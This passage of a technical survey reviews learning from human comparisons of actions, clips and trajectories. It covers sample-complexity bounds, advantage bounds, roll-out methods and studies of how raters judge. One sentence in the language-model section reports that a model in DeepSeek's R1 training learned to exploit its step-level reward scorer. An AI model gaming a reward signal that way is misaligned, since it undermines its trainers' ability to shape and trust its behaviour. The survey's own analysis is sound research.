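The Markov condition is easy to break without noticing. A policy that always goes left and then right is Markov, and so is one that always goes right and then left, but pooling their recordings recreates the impossible example. Data from several versions of a policy can have this problem, and so can runs steered by a person who remembers earlier choices. The simplest remedy is to add some randomness to every step, independent of what the robot did before. Pooled data is also sufficient if one of the policies covers the target well by itself and supplied a fair share of the runs.

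The basic theorem also requires the recordings to cover every policy the learner might choose. Jia and colleagues show that a pessimistic version, similar in spirit to FREEHAND, requires coverage of only the best policy.

Their Theorem 4 extends the result to trajectory comparisons, where the error is at most of order

H^(3/2) V_max e^(2V_max) √(C log(M/δ) / N)

Here V_max is the maximum return in noise units, and C is the worse of the per-step coverages of the two policies whose returns the learner wants to compare. The exponential factor from coverage is gone, but the one from saturation remains. Returns lie between 0 and V_max, so the slope factor is only about e^(V_max), and the printed exponent is probably twice as large as it needs to be. Jia and colleagues call the exponential dependence on V_max a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model. Their evidence is that other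 guarantees contain it too, which does not prove that it is unavoidable.

The improvement does not help language models when each token counts as an action, because the last state then identifies the whole response and per-step coverage is the same as per-trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues point this out in their analysis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. They expect the gain in tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

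### When the learner makes its own recordings

An online learner can improve its own coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty by *coverability*, which is the per-step coverage of all policies under the best data set anyone could collect. It is a property of the environment and does not depend on the reward. In the corridor it is 2, because choosing by coin toss at each gate covers all the options equally.

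Their algorithm receives only the total reward of each run. In each round, it chooses an optimistic policy and collects H runs. The first run follows this policy for one step and then switches to a fixed reference policy, the second follows it for two steps before switching, and so on. Switching at every possible point stops early and late actions from always occurring together. With two gates, an optimistic policy that always goes left and a reference policy that always goes right, the runs are left-right and left-left. The impossible data set had no left-left run.

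The number of runs needed is of order C_cov d H³/ε², where C_cov is the coverability and d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is about H times the known requirement for learning from step-by-step rewards. The theorem assumes that the candidates include the true reward and the optimal action values, and that a richer set of functions can represent one step of planning from any candidate.

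The learner also has to choose its reward estimate and its action values together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and then exploring optimistically with it can fail. The learner can keep visiting states that never reveal the error in the fitted reward, so collecting more data doesn't correct it.

The same paper extends the method to comparisons, pairing one run from the switching policy with one from the reference policy. The stated number of comparisons has the same form as before, which the paper describes as equivalent statistical efficiency. However, the formula omits a constant that depends on β, the factor that converts reward into noise units. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so β is the reward range in those units. The usual argument from the sigmoid's slope would make the missing constant exponential in β. As with P2R, the reference policy stays the same while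 the learner improves.

Learning from total rewards can also take exponentially more runs than learning from step-by-step rewards for a reason unrelated to the horizon. Chen and colleagues construct a family of problems with only two steps, known dynamics and a reward that depends on d features through a simple nonlinear function. About d²/ε² runs are enough to get within ε of the best policy when the learner sees a reward at each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of runs exponential in d to reliably get within 0.1.

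The problem is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat for almost every action and rises only near one unknown direction. The number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d, and a learner may have to try most of them. This is consistent with the positive result, because no data set of reasonable size could cover so many actions, and the coverability of these problems is also exponential in d.

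## Collecting and learning from action comparisons

The guarantees for trajectory algorithms contain a slope factor for the gap in reward between two whole runs. When a rater compares two actions in the same state, the gap is at most the reward that can be lost through one wrong decision. Zhan and colleagues use this fact in both of their papers, adapting REGIME to choose action comparisons in advance and FREEHAND to learn from comparisons already collected.

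### REGIME-action: choosing states and actions in advance

Zhan and colleagues call the first algorithm REGIME-action. It assumes that d known features describe each action in each state, and that the optimal advantage is a weighted sum of those features, with separate unknown weights for every step. They also assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. If it doesn't, it can first learn a model without any labels, as REGIME does. For each step h of the run, the algorithm works as follows:

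1. Choose two policies, π⁰ and π¹. Predict which states π⁰ reaches at step h, and compute the average features of the actions that each policy would take there. Pick the two policies whose averages differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, and repeat until there are N pairs.
2. For each pair, run π⁰ up to step h and record the state.
3. Draw one action from π⁰ and one from π¹ in that state.
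4. Ask a rater which action is better.
5. Fit the weights for step h by maximum likelihood. (The printed pseudocode minimises the log-likelihood here, but the text correctly maximises it.)

The final policy takes the action with the highest fitted advantage in every state.

The first step matters because in some states every question is useless. A robot walking along the left-hand wall cannot step onto the rug, so comparing its moves there reveals nothing about the rug. The rule favours a π⁰ that walks beside the rug and a π¹ that steps onto it. Each question needs only one partial run, because the robot can stop once it reaches the state, whereas REGIME needs two complete runs per question.

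Theorem 3 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of optimal if the number of labels is at least of order

N = λ κ_adv² B² R² H² d² log(1/δ) / ε²

ignoring further logarithms. The symbols are those of REGIME's formula, except that the weights now describe advantages, λ need only be at least 4R², and κ_adv is the slope factor for the gap between two actions.

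The algorithm needs N labels at each of the H steps, so the total is HN, or 50N for a 50-step task. With λ at its smallest allowed value, the total grows as H³κ_adv², compared with H⁵κ² for REGIME.

The factor H² in N follows from the link between returns and advantages, which makes a policy's loss equal to the total size of the advantages it gives up. To keep the total loss below ε, the learner must limit the loss per step to ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² labels. The third factor of H comes from fitting every step separately. A designer who knows that a mistake lowers the return by the same amount at every step, as in the room, can remove that factor by fitting one weight to all the labels.

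Like REGIME's formula, this one is a poor guide to how many labels to collect. For the 20-row room, with the unspecified quantities set to 1, it gives about 41,000 labels per step and 830,000 in total. REGIME's formula, with the same values, gives about 3 × 10²⁴.

### FREEHAND-action: learning from answers already collected

The offline algorithm, FREEHAND-action, is simpler still. For each step, it receives N records, each with a state, two actions and a label for which action was preferred. It fits an advantage function by maximum likelihood, for example with a neural network, and takes the action with the highest estimated advantage in every state. It doesn't need FREEHAND's set of candidate rewards or its hard search for the worst one.

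In exchange, Zhan and colleagues assume that near ties are rare. In the states that the optimal policy visits at any given step, the chance that a particular wrong action is within α of the best one must be at most

(α/α₀)^β

for every α. A larger β means fewer near ties. If β is infinite, every wrong action is worse than the best by at least α₀. The room satisfies this with α₀ = 1, because the cheapest mistake is one rug step. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and α₀, then β is 1.

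The coverage coefficient C_act compares two mean squared errors in the fitted gap between actions. The numerator uses states that the optimal policy visits, and pairs the optimal action with a random one. The denominator uses the recorded states and pairs. C_act is the largest ratio over all steps and candidate functions, and it is at most the product of three simpler ratios:

- how much more often the optimal policy visits a state than the data do
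- how much more often it takes an action than the first recorded action does
- how much more often a uniformly random choice picks an action than the second recorded action does

Suppose the data visit each of the optimal policy's states half as often as that policy does, the first recorded action is optimal half the time, and the second is uniformly random. Then C_act is at most 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The designer controls the last two ratios by choosing which actions to show raters, so only the first depends on how often the recordings visit each state.

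None of these ratios multiplies over the steps of a run. In the corridor with 20 gates, C_act is at most 2 if both recorded actions are chosen by coin toss, while the per-trajectory ratio is above a million. The rater also now compares left with right at each gate, so the two-gate recordings that could never identify the owner are no longer a problem.

Theorem 5 bounds the loss. Leaving out a factor that depends only on β, it is at most of order

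H |A| (κ_A² C_act log(HM/δ) / (α₀² N))^(β/(β+2))

where |A| is the number of actions, M is roughly the number of distinguishable advantage functions at one step, and κ_A is the slope factor for gaps between actions. The number of labels per step therefore grows as 1/ε to the power 1 + 2/β. This is 1/ε³ when β is 1, the usual 1/ε² when β is 2, and 1/ε when the best action wins by a fixed gap.

With a fixed gap, the best action still ranks first when the error in the fitted advantages is small, so the policy chooses a wrong action only in states where the error is at least α₀. The share of such states is at most proportional to the mean squared error, which falls as 1/N, so halving ε only doubles the number of labels needed. That number also scales with 1/α₀², so small gaps require many more labels.

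The theorem's printed factor for β, (2/β)^((β−2)/(β+2)), does not match its proof. The printed factor shrinks to zero as β grows, which would imply no loss under a fixed gap, however few labels there are. Carrying out the last step of the proof gives a factor that approaches 1 instead.

The theorem also omits a factor of r_max that appears in the proof. The data cover only the states on the optimal policy's path. After one wrong action, the robot may enter states it has learned nothing about, so the proof counts each wrong action as a loss of up to r_max, even where an optimal robot would recover at once. This factor is linear, so it does not bring back the exponential dependence on r_max.

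### Why earlier work needed full coverage

Zhu and colleagues had already analysed fitting Q* to action comparisons. They show that if the data cover every direction of the features well, the fitted values are accurate and the highest-scoring actions make a good policy. They give no guarantee for partial coverage, because they could not see how to make the learner pessimistic. A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of every policy it might choose, but comparisons based on Q* are about the value of taking an action and then playing optimally. They do not directly bound the value of taking that action and then following some other policy.

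Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by not using pessimism. They count how often the fitted policy leaves the optimal path, and the margin assumption keeps that number small. Their data need to cover only the states that the optimal policy visits.

When the learner knows the environment's dynamics, the link between returns and advantages suggests another way to choose a policy. A set of plausible advantage functions gives a worst-case loss for every policy, and the learner could choose the policy that minimizes it. The usual argument for pessimism would then work without a margin, but at the slower rate of 1/ε².

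### The exponential depends on the cost of one mistake

The *advantage bound*, B_adv, is the largest size of any optimal advantage, or the most that a single wrong action can cost when everything afterwards is optimal. Every advantage lies between −B_adv and 0, so two actions in the same state differ by at most B_adv. The slope factor is

κ_adv = 2 + e^(B_adv) + e^(−B_adv)

With action comparisons, the bounds in these guarantees therefore still grow exponentially, but in B_adv instead of r_max, and B_adv is never larger than r_max.

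Suppose a task has 50 steps, each earning up to 1 unit of reward, where a unit is the scale of the rater noise. The reward range is 50, and the slope factor for trajectories is about 5 × 10²¹. If any single mistake lowers the total reward by at most 2 units, the slope factor for actions is 9.5. Both guarantees contain the square of the slope factor, which is about 3 × 10⁴³ for trajectories and 91 for actions. The reward range is still 50, because a bad policy can make many small mistakes in one run.

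Recovery time gives a quick estimate of B_adv. If the robot can always rejoin the optimal path within k steps of a wrong action, counting the wrong action itself, it loses at most k units.

| Steps needed to recover | Advantage bound | κ_adv |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 150 |
| 10 | 10 | 22,000 |
| Never, after a mistake on the first step | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

In the last row, a single mistake loses all the reward, so B_adv equals r_max and switching to action comparisons does not reduce the slope factor.

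An appendix to the REGIME paper prints κ_adv with 2B_adv in the exponents, which gives 57 instead of 9.5 when B_adv is 2. The larger value is right if fitted advantages can lie between −B_adv and B_adv. True advantages are never positive, so a learner that restricts its estimates to between −B_adv and 0 can use the smaller value. The same restriction justifies κ_A in FREEHAND-action.

Even the correct slope factor can exaggerate how hard it is to learn to avoid a fatal mistake. The final policy needs only the best action in each state, and an action that forfeits 50 units loses practically every comparison, so one answer is enough to reject it in that state. Learning is harder when the learner uses features to generalize across states and the data compare each good action only with a fatal one. The answers are then nearly always the same, so they reveal little about how much better the good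 action is. Like REGIME, REGIME-action tends to choose such lopsided pairs. A designer who can recognise fatal actions beforehand should remove them from the robot's options. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and B_adv becomes the reward lost by the worst remaining mistake.

### Which tasks allow recovery

Zhan and colleagues expect B_adv to be much smaller than the horizon, even when every step earns reward, because a large advantage would mean that even the best policy could not easily recover from a wrong action. They cite a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell on imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert. The same quantity matters there, because if a mistake reduces the total reward by at most u once the expert takes over, a program that makes one mistake per run loses at most about u, instead of all the remaining reward.

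That argument explains what a small advantage bound means, but it doesn't show that most tasks have one. Zhan and colleagues don't measure B_adv in any task, and some simple cases suggest that its size depends heavily on the rules of the environment.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 unit of reward for every step of progress in a 50-step run. It loses 2 units if it stumbles and takes two steps to correct itself. If it falls, it loses 10 units when it needs ten steps to get up, and up to 50 when the fall ends the run. The robot can therefore have a slope factor of 22,000 or 5 × 10²¹, depending on whether it can get up after a fall.

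Very short actions avoid saturation but create the opposite problem, because raters' answers become nearly random. If each action is a motor command lasting a fraction of a second, the next command can correct almost any error, and a wrong command might reduce the total reward by only 0.1 units. Raters would then prefer the better command 52.5% of the time, and establishing which command is better in a single state would take about 3,100 labels.

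On a path beside a cliff, stepping off forfeits the rest of the run, so B_adv is as large as it can be. Stepping off is obviously bad, and the harder decision is how close to the edge to walk. Suppose the edge route saves time worth 0.5 units but carries a 2% chance of falling with 50 units still to come. The risk loses 1 unit on average, so the edge route is worse by 0.5, and a rater who weighs the risk correctly prefers the inner route 62% of the time. If stepping off is removed from the options, this part of the task has a small advantage bound.

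In a written proof, a valid but useless lemma adds a few lines, while a false step that the writer cannot delete ruins the whole proof. The false step lowers the reward by the full reward range, so the slope factor is the same whether we compare whole trajectories or single actions. If the writer can go back and replace the step, it lowers the reward by almost nothing.

Similarly, a programming agent that can run tests and edit its files can repair most bugs in a few extra steps, but it cannot restore the only copy of a database after deleting it. Backups and an undo command reduce B_adv directly.

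In all these cases, B_adv is based on an optimal agent taking over after the mistake. An agent that has not learned to get up after a fall or debug its own code will lose more.

### Building action comparisons from roll-outs

A designer can compare two actions by showing the rater two *roll-outs*, which are runs recorded from the same state. One begins with action a and the other with action b, and both follow the same policy afterwards. If that policy is optimal and nothing is random, the returns differ by exactly Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b). From the state beside the rug with eight moves left, going straight returns 8 and stepping onto the rug returns 7. The rater doesn't have to imagine what follows each action, and the gap between the returns still never exceeds B_adv.

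The obvious difficulty is that the learner needs an optimal continuation before it has learned one. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, solve this by starting at the last step, where there is no continuation, and working backward. Their algorithm, batched sequential action dueling (BSAD), does the following at each step:

1. Explore from the start of the run to reach the states at this step, favouring those it has seen least.
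2. In each state, pick an action that might still be the best, and the challenger with the best plausible record against it.
3. Record M runs with each action, using the actions already chosen for all later steps.
4. Ask the rater which batch has the higher average reward, and record the winner.
5. When one action in every state has beaten all the others with enough confidence, fix those actions and move back one step.

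BSAD never fits a reward or an advantage, so it needs only the order of the actions. In a task without randomness, a Bradley-Terry rater prefers the better action more than half the time, however small the gap between the two, and a larger gap makes the order clearer. The number of comparisons therefore depends on the smallest gap in the task and no longer grows exponentially with B_adv.

The drawback is that BSAD learns about each state separately. The number of runs it needs is of order

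S A³ H³ M log(1/δ) / (p² g²)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. g is the smallest amount by which the best action's chance of winning exceeds one half, and p is the highest probability with which any policy can reach the least accessible state. If no policy reaches some state more than 1% of the time, 1/p² is 10,000. The rater answers at most one question for every 2M runs.

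An error at a late step also affects learning at every earlier step. Suppose action x leads to a door with 6 units of reward behind it, and action y earns 1 unit immediately. If BSAD has already fixed the wrong later action, walking past the door, then x earns 0 in the roll-outs and the learner picks y.

### What random transitions do to roll-outs

Luck can distort comparisons of roll-outs, as it can any comparison of finished runs. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the worse action usually wins. Action 1 earns D with probability 1/D, and otherwise slightly less than 1. Action 2 always earns 1. With D = 10 and a usual outcome of 0.9, action 1 earns 1.81 on average, so it is clearly better. But it wins only when the lucky outcome occurs, so even a rater who never makes mistakes prefers it in only 10% of single comparisons, and more labels would make the learner more confident in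 the wrong action.

Comparing batches of runs fixes this because averaging reduces the effect of luck. In a small batch, one lucky run is enough to raise the average of action 1 above 1, so a batch of M runs wins with probability 1 − 0.9^M. This probability is 19% for two runs and 34% for four, and it first exceeds one half at seven runs, where it is 52%.

Batches also help with a noisy rater on the polished patch, where crossing is the better choice but wins only 47% of single comparisons. If the rater compares the batches' averages, crossing wins 59% of the time with two runs per batch and 62% with four. As the batches grow, the figure approaches 69%, the rate for a rater who compares the two gambles directly.

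For a general task, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best action wins more than half the comparisons if M is at least of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. In the example with D = 10, D²/Δ² is about 150, although seven runs are enough. In a 50-step task with a reward of up to 1 at every step and a smallest gap of 1, it is 2,500. Long runs therefore again require a lot of data when outcomes are random, although the amount grows with the square of the return instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches is not essentially harder than judging single runs if the batches are not too large, but a person cannot watch thousands of recordings for each question.

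A simulator can reduce the luck in a comparison by using the same random events, such as gusts of wind, in both roll-outs after the decision. Events that affect both runs equally then cancel out. This doesn't help with the polished patch, because only one of the two runs crosses it.

Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a two-step version of their example with D = 10. With batches of two and four, it settled on the worse policy, as the calculation above predicts. Larger batches found the best policy. As the batch size M grew, the number of runs needed first fell, because the answers became clearer, and then rose, because each question used more runs. With a suitable batch size, BSAD performed almost as well as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that sees the true rewards, and better than P2R and REGIME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is almost no harder than ordinary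 reinforcement learning. Their evidence comes from a tiny problem in which a program compared the batch averages without error, and their theorem also assumes a rater who never makes mistakes.

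## Which unit raters can judge

Action comparisons save labels only if raters judge which action leads to the better result when all later actions are as good as possible, as the formula assumes. Raters answer a different question if they look only at the immediate effect or expect a clumsy robot to stay clumsy. Much of the direct evidence comes from studies in which people compared clips of three moves in a small grid world.

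### What people weigh in a short clip

Knox and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to compare clips of a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs the van $1, or $2 on brick. A coin on the square adds $1 and a roadblock takes $1 away. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the run. The subjects first learned these rules and drove the van themselves, so the researchers knew which rewards the subjects had in mind. Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Of the 143 subjects, 58 did poorly on a comprehension test, and another 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The researchers excluded both groups, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

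They tested two explanations of these answers. A rater who follows *summed reward* adds up what the van earned during the clip. A rater who follows *regret* judges how much worse the moves were than optimal driving, which also depends on where the van started and ended. The table shows how well each explanation predicted answers that were not used to fit it. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual answer.

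| Model of the rater | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people better than summed reward does, but neither predicts them well. (Subjects could also answer "same", and even a perfect model has a loss of 0.693 on those answers.)

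The last row separately weights the value of the starting position, the reward earned in the clip and the value of the final position. With the weight on earned reward set to 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the final position and −0.53 for the starting position. Regret would put these at 1 for the final position and −1 for the starting position, and summed reward would put both at 0. People therefore gave the starting position about half the weight that regret does.

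That shortfall doesn't matter for action comparisons, because both actions start from the same state and its value cancels. Raters only need to give equal weight to the immediate reward and to what the next state makes possible, and the fitted weights of 1 and 0.94 are close to equal. This is the best evidence that people can judge something like the optimal action value. It is limited because the subjects knew the exact rewards and the clips had three moves instead of one. Nothing in the game was random either, so the study could not show whether people judge a decision or its outcome.

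A better model of the rater also helped the learner when there were few answers. Knox and colleagues split the human answers into batches and fitted a reward to each batch. With roughly 18 to 90 answers per batch, the regret formula produced a near-optimal policy more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest batches. With 180 or more answers per batch, both formulas always produced a near-optimal policy.

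In simulations on 100 random grids, each formula was also used to learn from answers that it had generated itself. With 30 answers, regret gave a near-optimal policy on 83 grids and summed reward did so on 73. With 3,000 answers, the figures were 96 and 91. These simulations measure how informative the answers would be if raters followed each formula, but not whether raters do follow it.

Fitting summed reward to people who judge by regret usually does little harm. Knox and colleagues (2023) simulated this mismatch in 1,080 training runs on small grids. They compared a learner that took the highest-scoring action with one that treated the scores as rewards and planned ahead. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which learner did better from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the best policy ends the task. Planning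 does no harm when the best score in each state is zero. Including extra steps with zero reward after the end of a run moved the best scores closer to zero, but not all the way.

### Changing what raters judge

A designer can also try to make raters answer the intended question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested several ways to do this, mostly with the same delivery game. In the first experiment, subjects saw each clip's summed reward or regret on the screen. In the second, they learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. In the third, they trained in the delivery game and were then tested in a spaceship game with different rewards. The fourth changed only the question. A control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

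The table shows how often answers matched the choice of an error-free rater following the intended model. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Match with summed reward | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teach the rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
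| Teach the rule, then change games | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Change the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In the last three experiments, both clips in a pair started from the same square, as the two options do in an action comparison. The control groups' answers matched regret 69% to 73% of the time and summed reward 54% to 60% of the time. People in this game therefore lean towards long-run judgments without any instruction. Asking about "decision-making" did not strengthen this tendency, and asking about "immediate outcomes" shifted answers slightly towards summed reward.

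Teaching regret worked in the original game but did not carry over to the new one. The paper attributes this failure to mental effort. On a seven-point scale, people who had learned the regret rule rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned summed reward. They rated their ability to work out the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0), but agreed with their rule more (6.6 against 4.8). They seem to accept that the future should count, but find regret tiring to calculate. The paper suggests that later work train people to estimate regret intuitively instead.

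Only nine or ten people supplied the 430 to 500 answers in each group, so one unusual person could shift a result noticeably. The significance tests don't account for this because they treat every answer as a separate observation.

A further experiment added chance to the game by making tunnels send the van to a random other tunnel, so that a good decision could turn out badly. With ten people per group, neither new question produced a significant shift towards the model it was meant to encourage. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved answers significantly towards regret, which does not take luck into account. Because wording can have unintended effects, a designer should test a question on a few raters with known rewards before buying labels in bulk.

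### Which future the rater imagines

A rater who considers an action's future consequences still has to assume how the agent will act afterward. Optimal action values are defined for an agent that acts perfectly from then on, but the rater has usually been watching one that makes mistakes.

MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that the numerical scores people give a learner depend on its current policy. For example, according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), trainers praise a mediocre action while it improves on earlier behaviour, then criticise it once the learner can do better. In the room example, an owner might praise a robot for spending one move on the rug when it used to spend five, then complain about the same move a week later. An algorithm that assumes the scores depend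 only on the move gets contradictory data.

MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm, COACH, on this behaviour. It treats each score as an estimate of the advantage under the current policy, meaning how much better the action is than what the learner usually does. COACH converges to a local optimum when the feedback has this form. The researchers used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

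Comparing two actions removes part of the problem. If a rater measures both against the learner's usual behaviour, that baseline cancels, but the preference still depends on what the rater imagines the robot will do next. In the earlier example, action x leads to a door with 6 units of reward behind it, and action y earns 1 unit at once. A rater who imagines a competent robot prefers x 99% of the time, while one who imagines a robot that always walks past the door prefers y 73% of the time.

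Answers that assume the current robot will continue after the action are still useful, because a policy that takes the better action in every state by this standard is at least as good as the current policy. But the answers go out of date as the robot learns, so a designer cannot pool them with later ones as if they described the same values. The guarantee that the gap stays below the advantage bound also no longer applies, because it assumes optimal play afterwards.

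Raters may also change their answers because they know a machine is learning from them. *Influencing Humans* cites experiments in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach the system norms they wanted it to have.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) model a rater who judges an incomplete run by its *bootstrapped return*, the reward so far plus the reward the rater expects to follow. That expectation may be wrong, but they show that a learner can still infer the rater's goals, whatever the rater believes.

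Potential shaping gives one way to see how this is possible. Let V̂(s) be the rater's guess about the reward still to come from state s, with a value of zero at the end of the task. If two clips start in the same state, the following step reward fits the rater's answers exactly:

r(s, a) + V̂(next state) − V̂(s)

Over a clip, all the guesses cancel except the first and last, and the first is the same for both clips. The added terms are potential shaping, so they don't change the best policy even if every guess is wrong.

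A learner that simply picks the winner of each action comparison lacks this protection. If the rater wrongly believes the door is locked, y wins and the learner takes y. A clip of the robot taking x and then opening the door corrects the mistake, because the rater sees the 6 units. Clips are therefore safer than single actions when raters know what they want but not how the environment works.

### How long a clip should be

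If one step can change the reward by at most c units, two clips of L steps differ in summed reward by at most cL, however long the full run is. Suppose c is 0.1 and a run has 1,000 steps. Whole runs can then differ by up to 100 units, which makes κ about 3 × 10⁴³, while clips of 25 steps can differ by at most 2.5 units, which makes κ about 14.

This limit assumes that raters ignore what happens after the clip, but the delivery studies suggest they consider it. For a rater who follows regret, the gap between two clips from the same state can be as large as L times the advantage bound. For example, the walking robot loses up to 50 units if it falls and can't get up. Two three-step clips can differ by at most 3 in summed reward, but if one of them ends in such a fall, a rater who thinks ahead sees a gap of about 50. The slope factor then rises from 22 to about 5 × 10²¹.

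Raters' answers about very short clips are nearly random, as they are for very short actions. Suppose one clip is better than another by g units at every step, and both last L steps. One answer then gives L²σ′(Lg) of information about g, as with a rug penalty that applies many times. This is greatest when the total gap, Lg, is about 2.4, where the better clip wins 92% of the time. If g is 0.1, the best length is 24 steps.

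| Clip length | Gap | How often the better clip wins | Information about g per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 20 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 92% | 44 |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.45 |

One answer about a 24-step clip is worth about 176 answers about single steps, while an answer about a 100-step clip is hardly better than one about a single step. This calculation assumes a difference that lasts through the whole clip. When a clip mixes good and bad steps, they partly cancel, and the answer doesn't show which steps mattered.

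Christiano and colleagues compared clips with single frames on simulated robotics tasks, using 700 simulated labels per run. Single frames did much worse, and the researchers judged that matching the results of clips would take far more comparisons. They found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They chose clips of one to two seconds because shorter clips did not make labelling much faster in early trials with people. In Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) also found that simulated robots learned better from 50-step clips than from single steps. Their rater was a program that did not need context, so the benefit to a human rater could be larger.

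Some clips also need to include the end of the task, because clips of equal length cannot show whether an extra step is good or bad. In the first stage of the delivery study, Knox and colleagues (2022) collected mostly ordinary three-move clips. Using the summed-reward formula, they learned a reward from these clips that led to a policy worse than random driving. They then added pairs in which only one clip reached the end of the task, or one reached it sooner than the other. With those answers included, the same formula could learn near-optimal driving.

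The learner has to work out for itself what happens after a clip. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a simulated robot arm. The system fits a reward to comparisons of short clips taken from anywhere in a run. It then learns a value function from the fitted reward and adds that value to the end of every sequence of moves it considers. On average, it needed less data than earlier methods that did not plan or that planned without seeking out uncertain options.

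The rater in these experiments was a program that compared true rewards. If human raters already take the future into account, adding a value function to the fitted reward could count later reward twice, unless the best fitted score in every state is zero.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm that can learn from comparisons of either actions or trajectories. For two actions in one state, it raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the other. For two trajectories, it does the same with the product of the action probabilities along each trajectory. They suggest that single-state comparisons give a richer signal and are easy to collect, since a rater can look at one frame of a video game instead of a whole video.

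Their experiments do not test whether people find this easier. In six control tasks, a program compared pairs of actions by estimating the long-run value of each and marking the higher one as preferred. The algorithm matched or beat a standard method that learned directly from rewards. This shows that accurate action labels are enough to learn good control, but the program needed the true rewards to produce them. A person looking at one frame would have to judge the long-run value of each action without those rewards.

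### Steps and turns in language models

A language model's response has natural units between a token and the whole text. In mathematics these are usually lines of reasoning, and in a conversation they are turns.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early comparison of training on step labels and training on final answers. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained one scoring model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. When each model picked the best of many candidate solutions, the model trained on step labels chose a correct one for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the other model.

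The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the unit of feedback may not explain the whole difference. The team therefore ran a smaller controlled comparison, in which the large step-scoring model labelled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Only the large experiment used human raters, however, and it did not isolate the effect of the unit.

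These labels also differ from action comparisons because the labellers marked each step as right or wrong instead of choosing between two possible next steps. A true but useless step counts as acceptable, although it may be a poor action. Correctness is easier to judge than the quality of an action because the labeller does not have to foresee the rest of the solution.

Human step labels are expensive, so later work often replaces them with roll-outs. A program has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, then labels the step by how often the final answer is right. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team compared roll-out labels with labels from humans and from a language model acting as a judge. Scorers trained on roll-out labels were generally worse, particularly at finding the step that contained an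 error. Roll-outs can mislabel a step because a capable model can recover from an error and a weak model can fail after a correct step.

Roll-outs therefore measure how well the current model continues from a step, and some human raters judge the same thing. Treating a repairable error as minor is reasonable when choosing the next step, but not when checking a proof.

DeepSeek reported in its early 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 that it had tried step-level scoring in reinforcement learning and dropped it. It was hard to divide general reasoning into clear steps and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Models did not label steps well enough, and human labeling did not scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer. DeepSeek still found step scores useful for ranking finished answers, where the model has less opportunity to exploit errors in the scores.

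Same-state comparisons are easier to obtain for agents that act in a simulated environment, because different attempts often pass through the same situation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares whole attempts and also finds states that several attempts share, then compares the actions taken there by the reward that followed. Adding the comparisons within states raised success by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and more than 9 on a shopping task, over comparing whole attempts alone. The environment supplied the reward automatically, so the result shows that finer feedback helps when the outcome is known, but it doesn't show whether people could provide that feedback.

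There is less evidence about turns in a conversation. *Influencing Humans* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, training pipelines do not yet widely use preferences over several turns. The delivery studies suggest that raters choosing between two replies may already consider what each will lead to, but participants in those studies did not judge text.

### Time, effort and agreement

Labelling time depends on how long the clips are and how hard the questions are, as well as on the number of comparisons. Abdelkareem and colleagues say that clips take raters less effort than full trajectories, but they give no timings.

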